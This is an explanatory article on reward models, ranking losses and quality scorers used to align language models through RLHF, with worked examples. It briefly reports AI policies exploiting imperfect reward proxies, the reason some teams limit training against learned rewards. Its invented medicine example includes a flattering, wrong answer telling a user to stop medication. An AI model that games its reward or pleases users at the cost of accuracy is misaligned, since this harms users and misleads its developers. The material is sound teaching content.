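# Ranking models and quality scorers as feedback for aligning language models with human preferences

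## How scored and ranked answers are used to train a language model

A ranking model orders several answers to the same question from best to worst, while a quality scorer scores a single answer. Developers use both to provide feedback for training language models. The language model writes answers, the ranking model or scorer judges them, and the developers use those judgements to steer the language model towards answers that people prefer. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the survey *RLHF* (2025), it became popular after the release of ChatGPT.

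A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The input is called the prompt, usually a question together with any earlier conversation, and the output is called the response. Because the draw is partly random, one prompt can produce many different responses. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and researchers use the word for the language model they are training. Training changes this distribution, making some responses more likely and others less likely.

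The model's initial distribution comes from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that this process does not make a model follow instructions as people mean them. Pretraining also leads the model to imitate any toxic, biased or false passages in the text.

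### The training sequence

Developers usually correct this in four steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model on them much as they trained it on ordinary text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates a limit of this method with a user who asks how to hack into a computer system. A good response would advise against it and outline the consequences. The ethical and contextual considerations behind such a response are difficult to write into a set of examples, and people find it easier to compare two finished responses.

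In the second step, developers collect preferences. The model produces two or more responses to one prompt, and annotators choose the better one or rank them all. The annotator can also be a language model. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the exact balance of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is unknown.

The reward model, which comes third, is typically a language model modified to take in a prompt and a response and return a single number as a score. Training uses a ranking loss, a formula that penalises pairs scored in the wrong order, to raise the score of the response annotators chose relative to the one they rejected. The trained reward model can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

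The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) gives the objective in its common form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response produced by the policy π, and r the reward model's score. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model before this training step. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. For a single response, the penalty is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If τ is 0.1 and the policy has made a response ten times likelier than before, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, which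 reduces a reward of 0.82 to 0.59. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty lets the policy improve by the learned reward without drifting too far from the reference model. The reward is only a proxy for human preference, and a policy that moves far enough can produce responses for which the proxy is wrong.

Attempts to train machines on people's judgements predate large language models. Jiang and colleagues trace early examples to the 1990s, when one agent learned to use advice that people gave it in a programming language. In the 2000s, other agents learned from numerical rewards supplied by users. Researchers then turned to comparisons, which are easier for people to give but harder to use. Christiano and colleagues proposed RLHF in 2017, and other groups applied it to tasks such as summarising text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and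 Bâra, 2026) credits InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, with the training sequence that is now standard.

Current practice keeps this sequence but adds more stages. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a complete recipe from Amazon with eight stages. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on about nine million examples and ends with RLHF. The six stages in between use reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and most of them take their rewards from checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The team put the preference reward last because they considered it the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit how long training optimizes against it.

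That final stage still raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. A language model also judges the answers in that benchmark, so part of the gain may reflect agreement between automatic judges.

### From ranking web pages to ranking answers

Search engines had to rank candidates long before chatbots did, because thousands of documents can match a query and the most relevant ones should appear first. Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that developed around this task. Practitioners collect queries with lists of documents and label each document's relevance, either with a grade or with a yes or no. They train a model to score the documents so that sorting by score reproduces the order of the labels. The trained model can then sort new lists.

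Liu and colleagues compare aligning a language model to ranking documents for a search query. The prompt corresponds to the query, the candidate responses to the documents, and human preference to relevance. Each response has a label between 0 and 1, which may come from human raters or a reward model. This correspondence lets alignment researchers use two decades of methods for learning from lists.

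Language models can also help train rankers. *Scaling Search Relevance* (2026) describes a working ranker for the App Store whose training data include millions of relevance labels from a fine-tuned language model.

The analogy with search engines is limited because a search engine sorts documents that other people wrote, and the sorted list is the product. In language-model training, the policy writes the candidates, so the responses to be judged change as the policy changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out a resulting mismatch between benchmarks, which test reward models on fixed collections of responses, and RLHF, in which a reward model scores only what the current policy produces.

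Preference is a looser notion than relevance. An annotator who picks one of two responses weighs correctness, safety, politeness, clarity and other things at once, as Oprea and Bâra observe, but the data record only the choice. Search engineers have faced the same kind of problem, and *Scaling Search Relevance* calls ranking with several objectives "a principled way to balance diverse objectives". Writers on language models often make a similar claim about human feedback.

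### The claim of balance

Language models trained this way are supposed to balance accuracy, ethical considerations and user satisfaction. *Technical foundations of large language models*, a German-language journal article, credits RLHF with more helpful and precise answers, better adherence to ethical guidelines and a more fitting style of communication. Toloka describes the responses of InstructGPT as "more accurate, ethical, and aligned with user expectations" than those of its predecessor, GPT-3, but this is weak evidence because Toloka sells training data for AI.

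The claim that feedback makes a language model helpful, harmless and honest combines two assertions. The first is that feedback raises all three qualities on average, compared with a model without this training. The second, which is much harder to establish, is that the model strikes a reasonable compromise where the qualities conflict. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of RLHF, argues that tensions between these qualities are inherent in the method.

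Developers who want a model to balance competing goals have to build that balance into its training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a language model using separate reward models for users' "love" reactions, helpfulness as expert annotators judge it, and safety. The "love" reward model favoured some unsafe responses. Filtering its training data helped only marginally, so the developers relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

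Testing the claim requires defining its terms. Accuracy is how well a response's factual content agrees with the best available evidence. (Researchers also speak of the accuracy of a reward model, meaning how often it puts a pair of responses in the right order; "pairwise accuracy" is a clearer name for that.) Ethical considerations could include fairness, privacy and more, but most experiments measure only whether a response avoids harm to the user or others, which is usually called "safety". User satisfaction is how much the user likes the response on receiving it. It differs from helpfulness, which an annotator with more knowledge or time may judge quite differently. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists factuality, safety and helpfulness as the main objectives of preference alignment. The first two match the claim's terms, but helpfulness only approximates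 user satisfaction.

To illustrate the conflict, suppose a user who has been taking a prescribed medicine feels better and asks whether to stop, and the policy produces four responses. Response A explains, correctly but drily, that feeling better does not show that the treatment is complete, and that the user should speak to the prescriber before stopping. B gives roughly the same advice with more warmth and less precision. C congratulates the user and says that it is fine to stop. D declines to discuss medicines. The marks below are invented, as are the weights used to combine them into an overall label (0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for satisfaction).

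| Response | Accuracy | Safety | Satisfaction | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and dry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| B: accurate enough, warmer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| C: pleasing and wrong | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| D: a refusal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

The sum for A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The overall order is A, B, D, C. Ranking by satisfaction alone would give C, B, A, D, with the dangerous answer first. Other weights could give different orders.

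Answer D shows why it is useful to score accuracy, safety and helpfulness separately. The refusal contains no claims about the medicine, so its accuracy score is in the middle of the scale. It is safe in that it encourages nothing harmful, but it doesn't help the person who asked. Under the annotation guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), annotators similarly rate helpfulness without regard to safety and count a bare refusal as unhelpful.

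### Which answer is better, and how good it is

A ranking model puts these four responses in order, as A, B, D, C. A quality scorer can take A alone and return 0.82. When a language model is the judge, the two tasks use different prompts. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) includes one prompt for briefly justifying and scoring a single answer from 1 to 10, and another for ranking several answers presented together. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, calls judgements of order "ordinal feedback" and judgements of amount "cardinal feedback".

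A ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of labels, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The first describes an excellent, a middling and a terrible response, and the second describes three responses of almost equal merit, but a method that learns only from the order treats both lists identically. A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the responses are good. If the policy had produced only poor responses, a ranking model would still put one of them first.

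Most reward models return a number even when their training data contain only comparisons, so it is easy to confuse ranking models with quality scorers. Training on comparisons depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten to both scores leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so a score of 12 has no meaning by itself. The gap between two scores reflects how reliably annotators prefer one response to the other, so it can be large when nearly all of them prefer a response that is only slightly better.

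Oprea and Bâra write that a reward model learns to rank two responses and does not learn what makes a response good in an absolute sense, but in the same paper they present its score as a way to quantify quality. The first claim is safer, and even ranking is hard to learn. Oprea and Bâra trained ten models on a public Anthropic dataset of paired dialogue responses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of chosen from rejected responses, none reached 0.74. Adding explicit information on length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best result to 0.84.

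A quality scorer can show how much better one answer is than another, which a ranking does not, but only if its scores are reliable. People use rating scales inconsistently. One annotator may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and many avoid the ends of the scale. The extra information may also be modest. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses HelpSteer3, a data set that holds comparisons, scores and written comments on the same responses, and finds that the comparisons alone carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' aggregate preference. That test favours comparisons because its target is itself a preference, and the survey acknowledges that more specific aims, such as finding the faulty step in an argument, need richer feedback.

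The term "reward model" adds to the confusion because it describes a role that either a ranking model or a quality scorer can fill. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models perform the same task as the automatic metrics used to evaluate text, and that researchers in two largely separate fields have given this task redundant names and repeated each other's mistakes.

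### What developers do with the judgement

The simplest use is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses and the user sees only the one the judge picks. Selection does not change the policy. In the medicine example, the user would receive A. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) used selection to compare reward models trained on ratings with those trained on rankings.

Developers can also use the judgement to build training data. They may fine-tune the policy on A, or turn the ranking into pairs. Four ranked responses yield six pairs, from "A over B" to "D over C", and a training method can raise the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the other. Some teams repeat the cycle, using the improved policy to write the next batch of candidates.

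Finally, the judgement can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, as in the fourth step of the standard sequence. The size of the scores then matters, as well as their order. Selection would pick A whether it led by 0.11 or 0.01. In the RLHF objective, however, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best attainable policy as halving τ. Either change moves the policy further from its starting point, even though the order of the four responses stays the same.

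## Turning comparisons and rankings into scores

A reward model has to return a number, but annotators usually only choose between responses or rank them. A loss function penalises scores that disagree with these judgements, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total penalty over the data. Most of these losses come from the field of learning to rank. They differ in which mistakes they penalise most and how much of the original judgement they use.

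### The Bradley-Terry model

The statisticians Bradley and Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives every item a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) gives the formula in two equivalent forms, here written for responses i and j with scores s_i and s_j:

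$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

The expression i ≻ j means an annotator prefers i to j, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If i scores 1 point higher than j, its chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. A lead of 2 gives 88 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. The chance never reaches 100 per cent, however large the lead, so the model always allows for an annotator who makes a mistake or has unusual taste.

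*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the logistic curve by assuming that the difference in quality between two responses is random and follows a logistic distribution centred on the difference between their scores. Human judgements may not vary in this way. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

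To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. For one comparison, in which the annotator preferred response w to response l, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

Suppose the model scores one response 1 point higher than the other, which gives it a 0.73 probability of being preferred. If the annotator chose that response, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is 1.31. The strength of the correction equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training therefore changes the scores most when the model strongly favored the response that the annotator rejected.

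### InstructGPT's ranking data

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes how to apply this loss to rankings. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses to a prompt, which they put in order. The resulting data covered 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a contractor who read one prompt and ranked nine responses supplied 36 comparisons. The reward model's loss was the average over all the pairs from a prompt:

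$$L=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

The researchers first shuffled all the pairs and trained on them as separate examples. After a single pass through the data, the model had overfitted, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and each of the K responses in a ranking could appear in K − 1 separate updates. The researchers then processed all the pairs from one prompt together, so the model had to score each response only once. For nine responses, this took 9 passes through the network instead of 36. The model's accuracy on unseen comparisons also improved.

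The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI also divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of contractors in the group left out with 69.6 per cent. The learned scores therefore carried over to new annotators from the same pool, though they were no more reliable than the annotators' agreement with one another would suggest.

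A ranking also reflects the instructions the annotators received. For the training data, OpenAI asked its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when criteria conflicted. For the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the team really cared about. The reward model therefore learned to prioritize helpfulness, and nothing in the loss function could have corrected it towards truthfulness and harmlessness.

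Many developers keep fewer comparisons than OpenAI did. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses a common approach in which developers sample N responses, identify the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. A larger N makes the chosen response better, but the paper argues that the quality of the data also depends on which comparisons it contains. In the medicine example, pairing the best response with the worst would keep only "A over C", so the reward model would learn nothing directly about whether the warmer answer B is better than the refusal D.

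### Scoring one response or comparing two

The simplest alternative to comparisons is pointwise regression, which trains the model to reproduce each response's label. With ψ for the label and s for the score, the squared-error loss over a list is

$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\psi_k-s_k)^2$$

For labels between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues also test a version that first passes the score through the logistic function and then penalises its distance from the label:

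$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\psi_k\log\sigma(s_k)+(1-\psi_k)\log(1-\sigma(s_k))\big]$$

Pointwise losses give scores a fixed meaning, but a model with a small error can still rank responses wrongly. The labels in the medicine example are 0.82 for A, 0.71 for B, 0.54 for D and 0.37 for C. A model that scores every response 0.20 too low has a total squared error of 0.16 but ranks all four correctly. A model that gives A 0.75, B 0.76 and the other two their exact labels has a total squared error of about 0.007 but ranks B above A.

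Pairwise losses penalise such reversals directly. RankSVM, which Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, introduced in 2002, learned from records of which search results people clicked. Earlier methods typically needed relevance judgements from experts, which were difficult and expensive to obtain. Its loss for a pair in which i should rank above j is the hinge loss:

$$L=\max\big(0,\;1-(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

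The penalty is zero once the better item's score is at least 1 higher than the other's, so pairs with that margin stop affecting training. Below that margin, the penalty grows linearly as the lead shrinks or reverses.

RankNet replaced the hinge with a logistic curve. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained a neural network to score documents and tested it on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine. Their loss for a correctly labelled pair is

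$$L=\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

The loss used to train RankNet, a search ranker from 2005, is the Bradley-Terry loss in another notation, so a standard reward model has the same training objective. The penalty shrinks as the preferred item's score rises further above the other's, but it never reaches zero. For badly misordered pairs, the penalty grows roughly linearly with the score gap, and Burges and colleagues expected this to handle wrong labels better than a squared penalty.

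RankNet can also learn from probabilities in place of firm choices. If P is the proportion of people who prefer i to j, the loss becomes

$$L=-P\,(s_i-s_j)+\log\big(1+e^{s_i-s_j}\big)$$

A tied pair has P = 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. In an experiment on artificial data, adding tied pairs barely changed the share of pairs the network ordered correctly.

Giving each item a single score forces the comparisons between items to be consistent. If people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, and B to C 60 per cent of the time, the logistic formula implies that they prefer A to C 69 per cent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as when a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for scores to fit all the comparisons, which is that the log odds add up to zero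 around every circle of compared items.

### Learning from the whole list

Pairwise training takes a list apart before learning from it. *Learning to rank*, the 2007 paper behind ListNet, objected that ranking is a prediction about a list, and proposed losses that take whole lists as training examples. The form that Liu and colleagues use for language models is

$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j\psi_j}\,\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

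The first fraction is a response's share of the total label. The second, called a softmax, turns the scores into shares that also add up to 1. The loss is lowest when the two sets of shares match. In the medicine example, the target shares are 34 per cent for A, 29 for B, 22 for D and 15 for C. ListNet's loss depends on the sizes of the labels as well as their order.

ListMLE, from 2008, uses only the order. It relies on the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and continues until none are left. At every step, a response's chance of being next is its share of the exponentiated scores still in play. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

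$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

The ListMLE loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose a model gives A, B, D and C scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. A has a 64 per cent chance of coming first. With A removed, B has a 67 per cent chance of coming next, and D has a 73 per cent chance of coming before C. Multiplying the three gives a probability of 31 per cent for the full order, and a loss of 1.16. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

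*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure. The pairwise loss adds up the six pairs from the medicine example as if they were independent judgements, which they are not. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared training on pairs with training on the full ranking, for a linear reward function. If annotators rank as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, both methods converge on the right scores as the data grow, but the full-ranking method makes better use of large samples. The result supports InstructGPT's use of pairs as sound, though somewhat inefficient.

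Real rankings are noisier than the theorem assumes. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) list several sources of noise, including inconsistent annotators, near-ties, and errors by the reward models that produce rankings automatically. To give a full ranking, an annotator must order every pair of responses, even those that are about equally good, and ListMLE treats the resulting order as correct. Wu and colleagues add a term to the loss to allow for the possibility that the recorded ranking is wrong. In their experiments, this helped most when the errors were severe and affected the top ranks, and it did little harm when the labels were clean.

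### Discounted cumulative gain

The plain pairwise loss makes no distinction between a mistake at the top of a list and one at the bottom. Someone using a search engine cares far more about the top, and search engineers therefore evaluate rankings with measures that depend on position. The most common is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which in the present notation is

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+\mathrm{rank}_i)}$$

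The numerator is the gain, which rises with the label. The denominator is the discount, which is 1 at the first position, 1.58 at the second, 2 at the third and 2.32 at the fourth. Dividing DCG by the highest DCG possible for the same items gives normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect order.

For the medicine responses, the order A, B, D, C has the highest possible DCG, 1.52. Sorting by satisfaction alone (C, B, A, D) puts the dangerous answer first and lowers the DCG to 1.27, for an NDCG of 0.84. The worst possible order of these four responses has an NDCG of 0.81, only slightly lower. Search engines typically grade documents from 0 to 4, so gains run from 0 to 15 and a bad order lowers the NDCG much more. With labels between 0 and 1, the gains are closer together, and an NDCG means little without the range of values possible for that list.

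*From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) shows how counting pairs can conflict with these measures. Suppose a list has two relevant documents, at positions 1 and 15. Thirteen irrelevant documents stand above the second, which makes 13 pairwise errors. Moving the relevant documents to positions 4 and 10 reduces the errors to 11. However, if each relevant document has a gain of 1, DCG drops from 1.25 to 0.72 because the top result is no longer relevant.

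Ordinary gradient descent cannot train on DCG directly, because DCG depends on the scores only through the order they produce. Gradient descent measures how the objective changes when a score moves slightly, then moves the score in the direction that helps. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.9, raising B to 1.99 leaves the order and the DCG unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move. When B passes 2.0, the two swap places and DCG jumps by 0.048, but the gradient does not exist at the jump, so it gives no direction there either.

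### LambdaRank

Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, found a way around this problem in 2006. Training needs only gradients, so they sorted the items by their current scores and then specified directly how hard to push each one up or down. In the version that became standard, LambdaRank takes the push that RankNet would apply to a pair and multiplies it by the change in NDCG that would follow if the two items swapped places. Liu and colleagues write the corresponding loss, with DCG in place of NDCG, as

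$$L=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\mathrm{rank}_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\mathrm{rank}_j)}\right|$$

The first factor of the weight Δ is the difference in gain, and the second is the difference between the two positions. If the model currently predicts the order A, B, D, C for the medicine responses, the six weights are as follows.

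| Pair | Positions | Difference in gain | Difference in position factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 and 4 | 0.473 | 0.569 | 0.269 |
| A and D | 1 and 3 | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0.156 |
| B and C | 2 and 4 | 0.343 | 0.200 | 0.069 |
| A and B | 1 and 2 | 0.130 | 0.369 | 0.048 |
| B and D | 2 and 3 | 0.182 | 0.131 | 0.024 |
| D and C | 3 and 4 | 0.162 | 0.069 | 0.011 |

The pair A and C has a weight of about 0.27, eleven times the 0.024 for B and D. A plain pairwise loss would weight both pairs equally. The effect of position is clearest in neighbouring pairs. A and B, at the top, have four times the weight of D and C, even though D and C differ more in gain.

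The push on a pair depends on both its weight and the RankNet factor, which is small when the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. With the scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the earlier example, A leads C by 3 and B leads D by 1. The push is then 0.013 on A and C and 0.006 on B and D, so the first is only about twice the second. As training changes the scores, the positions change too, and the algorithm recalculates the weights.

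The swap weight came from experiment, not proof. Burges describes a way to check that it maximises NDCG, which is to nudge a trained model's parameters in random directions and measure NDCG on many queries. If NDCG falls in all of 459 random directions, one can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than one direction in a hundred would improve it. LambdaRank passed such tests, which indicates that it reaches a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters improves NDCG.

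The logarithmic discount emphasizes the top of a ranking, which suits a person reading down a page of results. A chatbot's user normally sees one response, so for language models the discount is a convention carried over from ranking results. It still directs training towards separating the best response from the rest, and Liu and colleagues adopted the loss to train a policy on ranked responses.

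### What comparisons leave undetermined

As described earlier, adding the same number to both scores in a pair leaves the fit to the data unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the general rule. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt x alone, and add it to the score of every response y:

$$s'(x,y)=s(x,y)+c(x)$$

Adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt to every response's score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry probabilities, because c(x) cancels in the difference between two scores for the same prompt. It also cancels in the Plackett-Luce formula, where it multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by exp(c(x)).

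The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the data give no basis for comparing scores across prompts. If the best answer to a question about tax scores 5 and response A scores 2, the tax answer is not necessarily better. In practice, one network scores all prompts, and its constants may be similar, but the training loss does not push them to be.

Statisticians usually set the constant by convention, for instance by requiring all scores to add up to zero. OpenAI shifted the scores from InstructGPT's reward model so that responses written by its contractors averaged zero. The shift was the same for every prompt, so it left any differences between prompts in place.

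Adding a prompt-dependent constant c(x) to the scores does not affect best-of-n selection, which compares responses to the same prompt. In the RLHF objective, it changes the expected reward for that prompt by the same amount whatever the policy does, so the best policy stays the same. But it matters when a developer sets a threshold, for example to discard training responses below a certain score or to withhold an answer that is not good enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises that safety gates, and systems that route requests between models, need an additional calibration step to turn reward scores into meaningful probabilities.

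Another remedy is to collect judgements of whether a response is acceptable, as well as how it compares with others. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) does this by adding an outside option to the choices. The score is then the log odds of choosing the response over the outside option, so a response is acceptable for that prompt only if its score is positive. In the medicine example, an annotator could reject C, whereas in a ranking they could only place it last.

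Scores that predict annotators' choices well may still not measure quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who attend to only part of what matters and otherwise fall back on habits, such as preferring familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly. The fitted score then mixes quality with habit, and comparisons alone cannot separate them.

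The size of a gap between scores is also uncertain, especially when the gap is large. With a lead of 5, the lower-scoring response should win about once in 150 comparisons, and with a lead of 7, about once in 1,100. Distinguishing these two leads would take hundreds of judgements of the same pair, and most data sets have one or a few. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a true numerical reward exists at all, beyond the order it produces, when comparisons are the only data.

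A single ranking carries even less information about gaps. For any given set of model scores, ListMLE and the plain pairwise losses give the same penalty for the earlier lists of labels, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49), because they use only the order of the labels. Losses that use the label values distinguish the lists. ListNet's target shares are 66, 33 and 1 per cent for the first list and 34, 33 and 33 per cent for the second. LambdaRank's weight for the pair formed by the first and third responses, if the model ranks them correctly, is 0.49 in the first list and 0.01 in the second.

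These losses can only use gaps that someone has measured, so when annotators gave only an order, the labels have to come from somewhere else. Liu and colleagues had a trained ranking model compare every pair of responses in a list and used each response's average probability of winning as its label. A label of 0.99 then means only that the response would almost always beat the others in its list.

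## Models that judge the quality of an answer

A quality scorer rates a single response, either overall or on one criterion such as factual accuracy. It takes the prompt and the response as input, and sometimes also a good answer written in advance as a reference, or a list of criteria. Developers build scorers in several ways, and the meaning of a score such as 0.8 depends on the method used.

### Kinds of scorer

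The most direct way to train a quality scorer is pointwise regression on ratings that people gave to a large number of responses. The score predicts the rating an average annotator would give. COMET, a family of models that score translations, works this way. *WildReward* (2026) learns from real users' interactions with language models and uses ordinal regression, which treats ratings as ordered steps without assuming that the steps are equal in size. A regression scorer reproduces its raters' habits and can be very inaccurate on responses unlike the ones they rated.

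Some developers train a scorer to return several numbers, because one overall rating doesn't show why a response did well. Nvidia's HelpSteer data, first released in 2023, contain separate ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a scorer trained on them can predict a rating for each attribute. The attributes can overlap, though, since a correct answer will usually also seem helpful. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *MatrixReward* that using highly correlated criteria can count the same merit twice.

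The standard reward model in RLHF is discriminative, meaning that it outputs a number rather than text. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which an added layer turns a pretrained language model's final internal state into a single score. Because the reward model learns from comparisons, only the difference between two scores for the same prompt is meaningful.

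These models can be poor at predicting which answer people will prefer. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on pairs of answers where a human had picked a clear winner. A public reward model picked the same winner in 57 per cent of coding pairs, little better than chance, and in 71 per cent of mathematics pairs. The researchers' own model did so in 72 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the subject.

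A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. Developers train it to read a prompt with two responses and name the better one, often after some written reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs a number, so they commonly pair each new response with a reference response and use the model's probability that the new one is better. That probability measures the model's confidence in its verdict, which can be high even when one answer is only slightly better. Wang and colleagues add that the probabilities often collapse to near 0 or 1 when the model reasons first. This is likely because the reasoning has already settled the verdict and the last token only repeats it.

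A language-model judge needs no special training. Developers give a general-purpose model the response and a rubric, and ask for scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used a rubric with scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Other developers generate a new rubric for every prompt. In MatrixReward, one language model reads a prompt with four sample responses and writes three to five weighted criteria, and a different model judges new responses against them.

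The rubric lists what the judge should look at, but it doesn't define what a 4 means. Shen and colleagues point out that, without a reference answer, the same mark may reflect different standards for different prompts or judges. A single judge can also give the same response different ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times, with some randomness in their output. Even the most stable judges gave their most frequent rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Most ratings fell in a narrow band near the top of the scale, so ties were common and a small change in a rating could change the order of the responses.

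Programmatic checks need no training data. A developer writes a rule, for example that a reply must not contain the letter u, and the program returns a pass or a fail. The check tests only that rule, so nonsense passes if it has no u in it. Learned scorers, by contrast, can miss whether a reply obeys such a rule. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) gave models four responses, one of which obeyed an instruction of this kind, and the best model picked it only 66 per cent of the time.

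Because these scorers fail in different ways, developers combine them. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 describes rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests. The team kept learned scorers out of the reasoning rewards because it expected the model to exploit them during large-scale training. Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 lists three sources of reward: rules, a language model that compares the response with a reference answer, and, for requests without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences. Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe uses a similar division.

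### Calibration

A scorer is calibrated if its marks match what happens. If people are satisfied with 80 out of every 100 answers that it marks 0.8, and the same holds for its other marks, it is perfectly calibrated. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines by sorting the predictions into bins of similar confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b\,\big|$$

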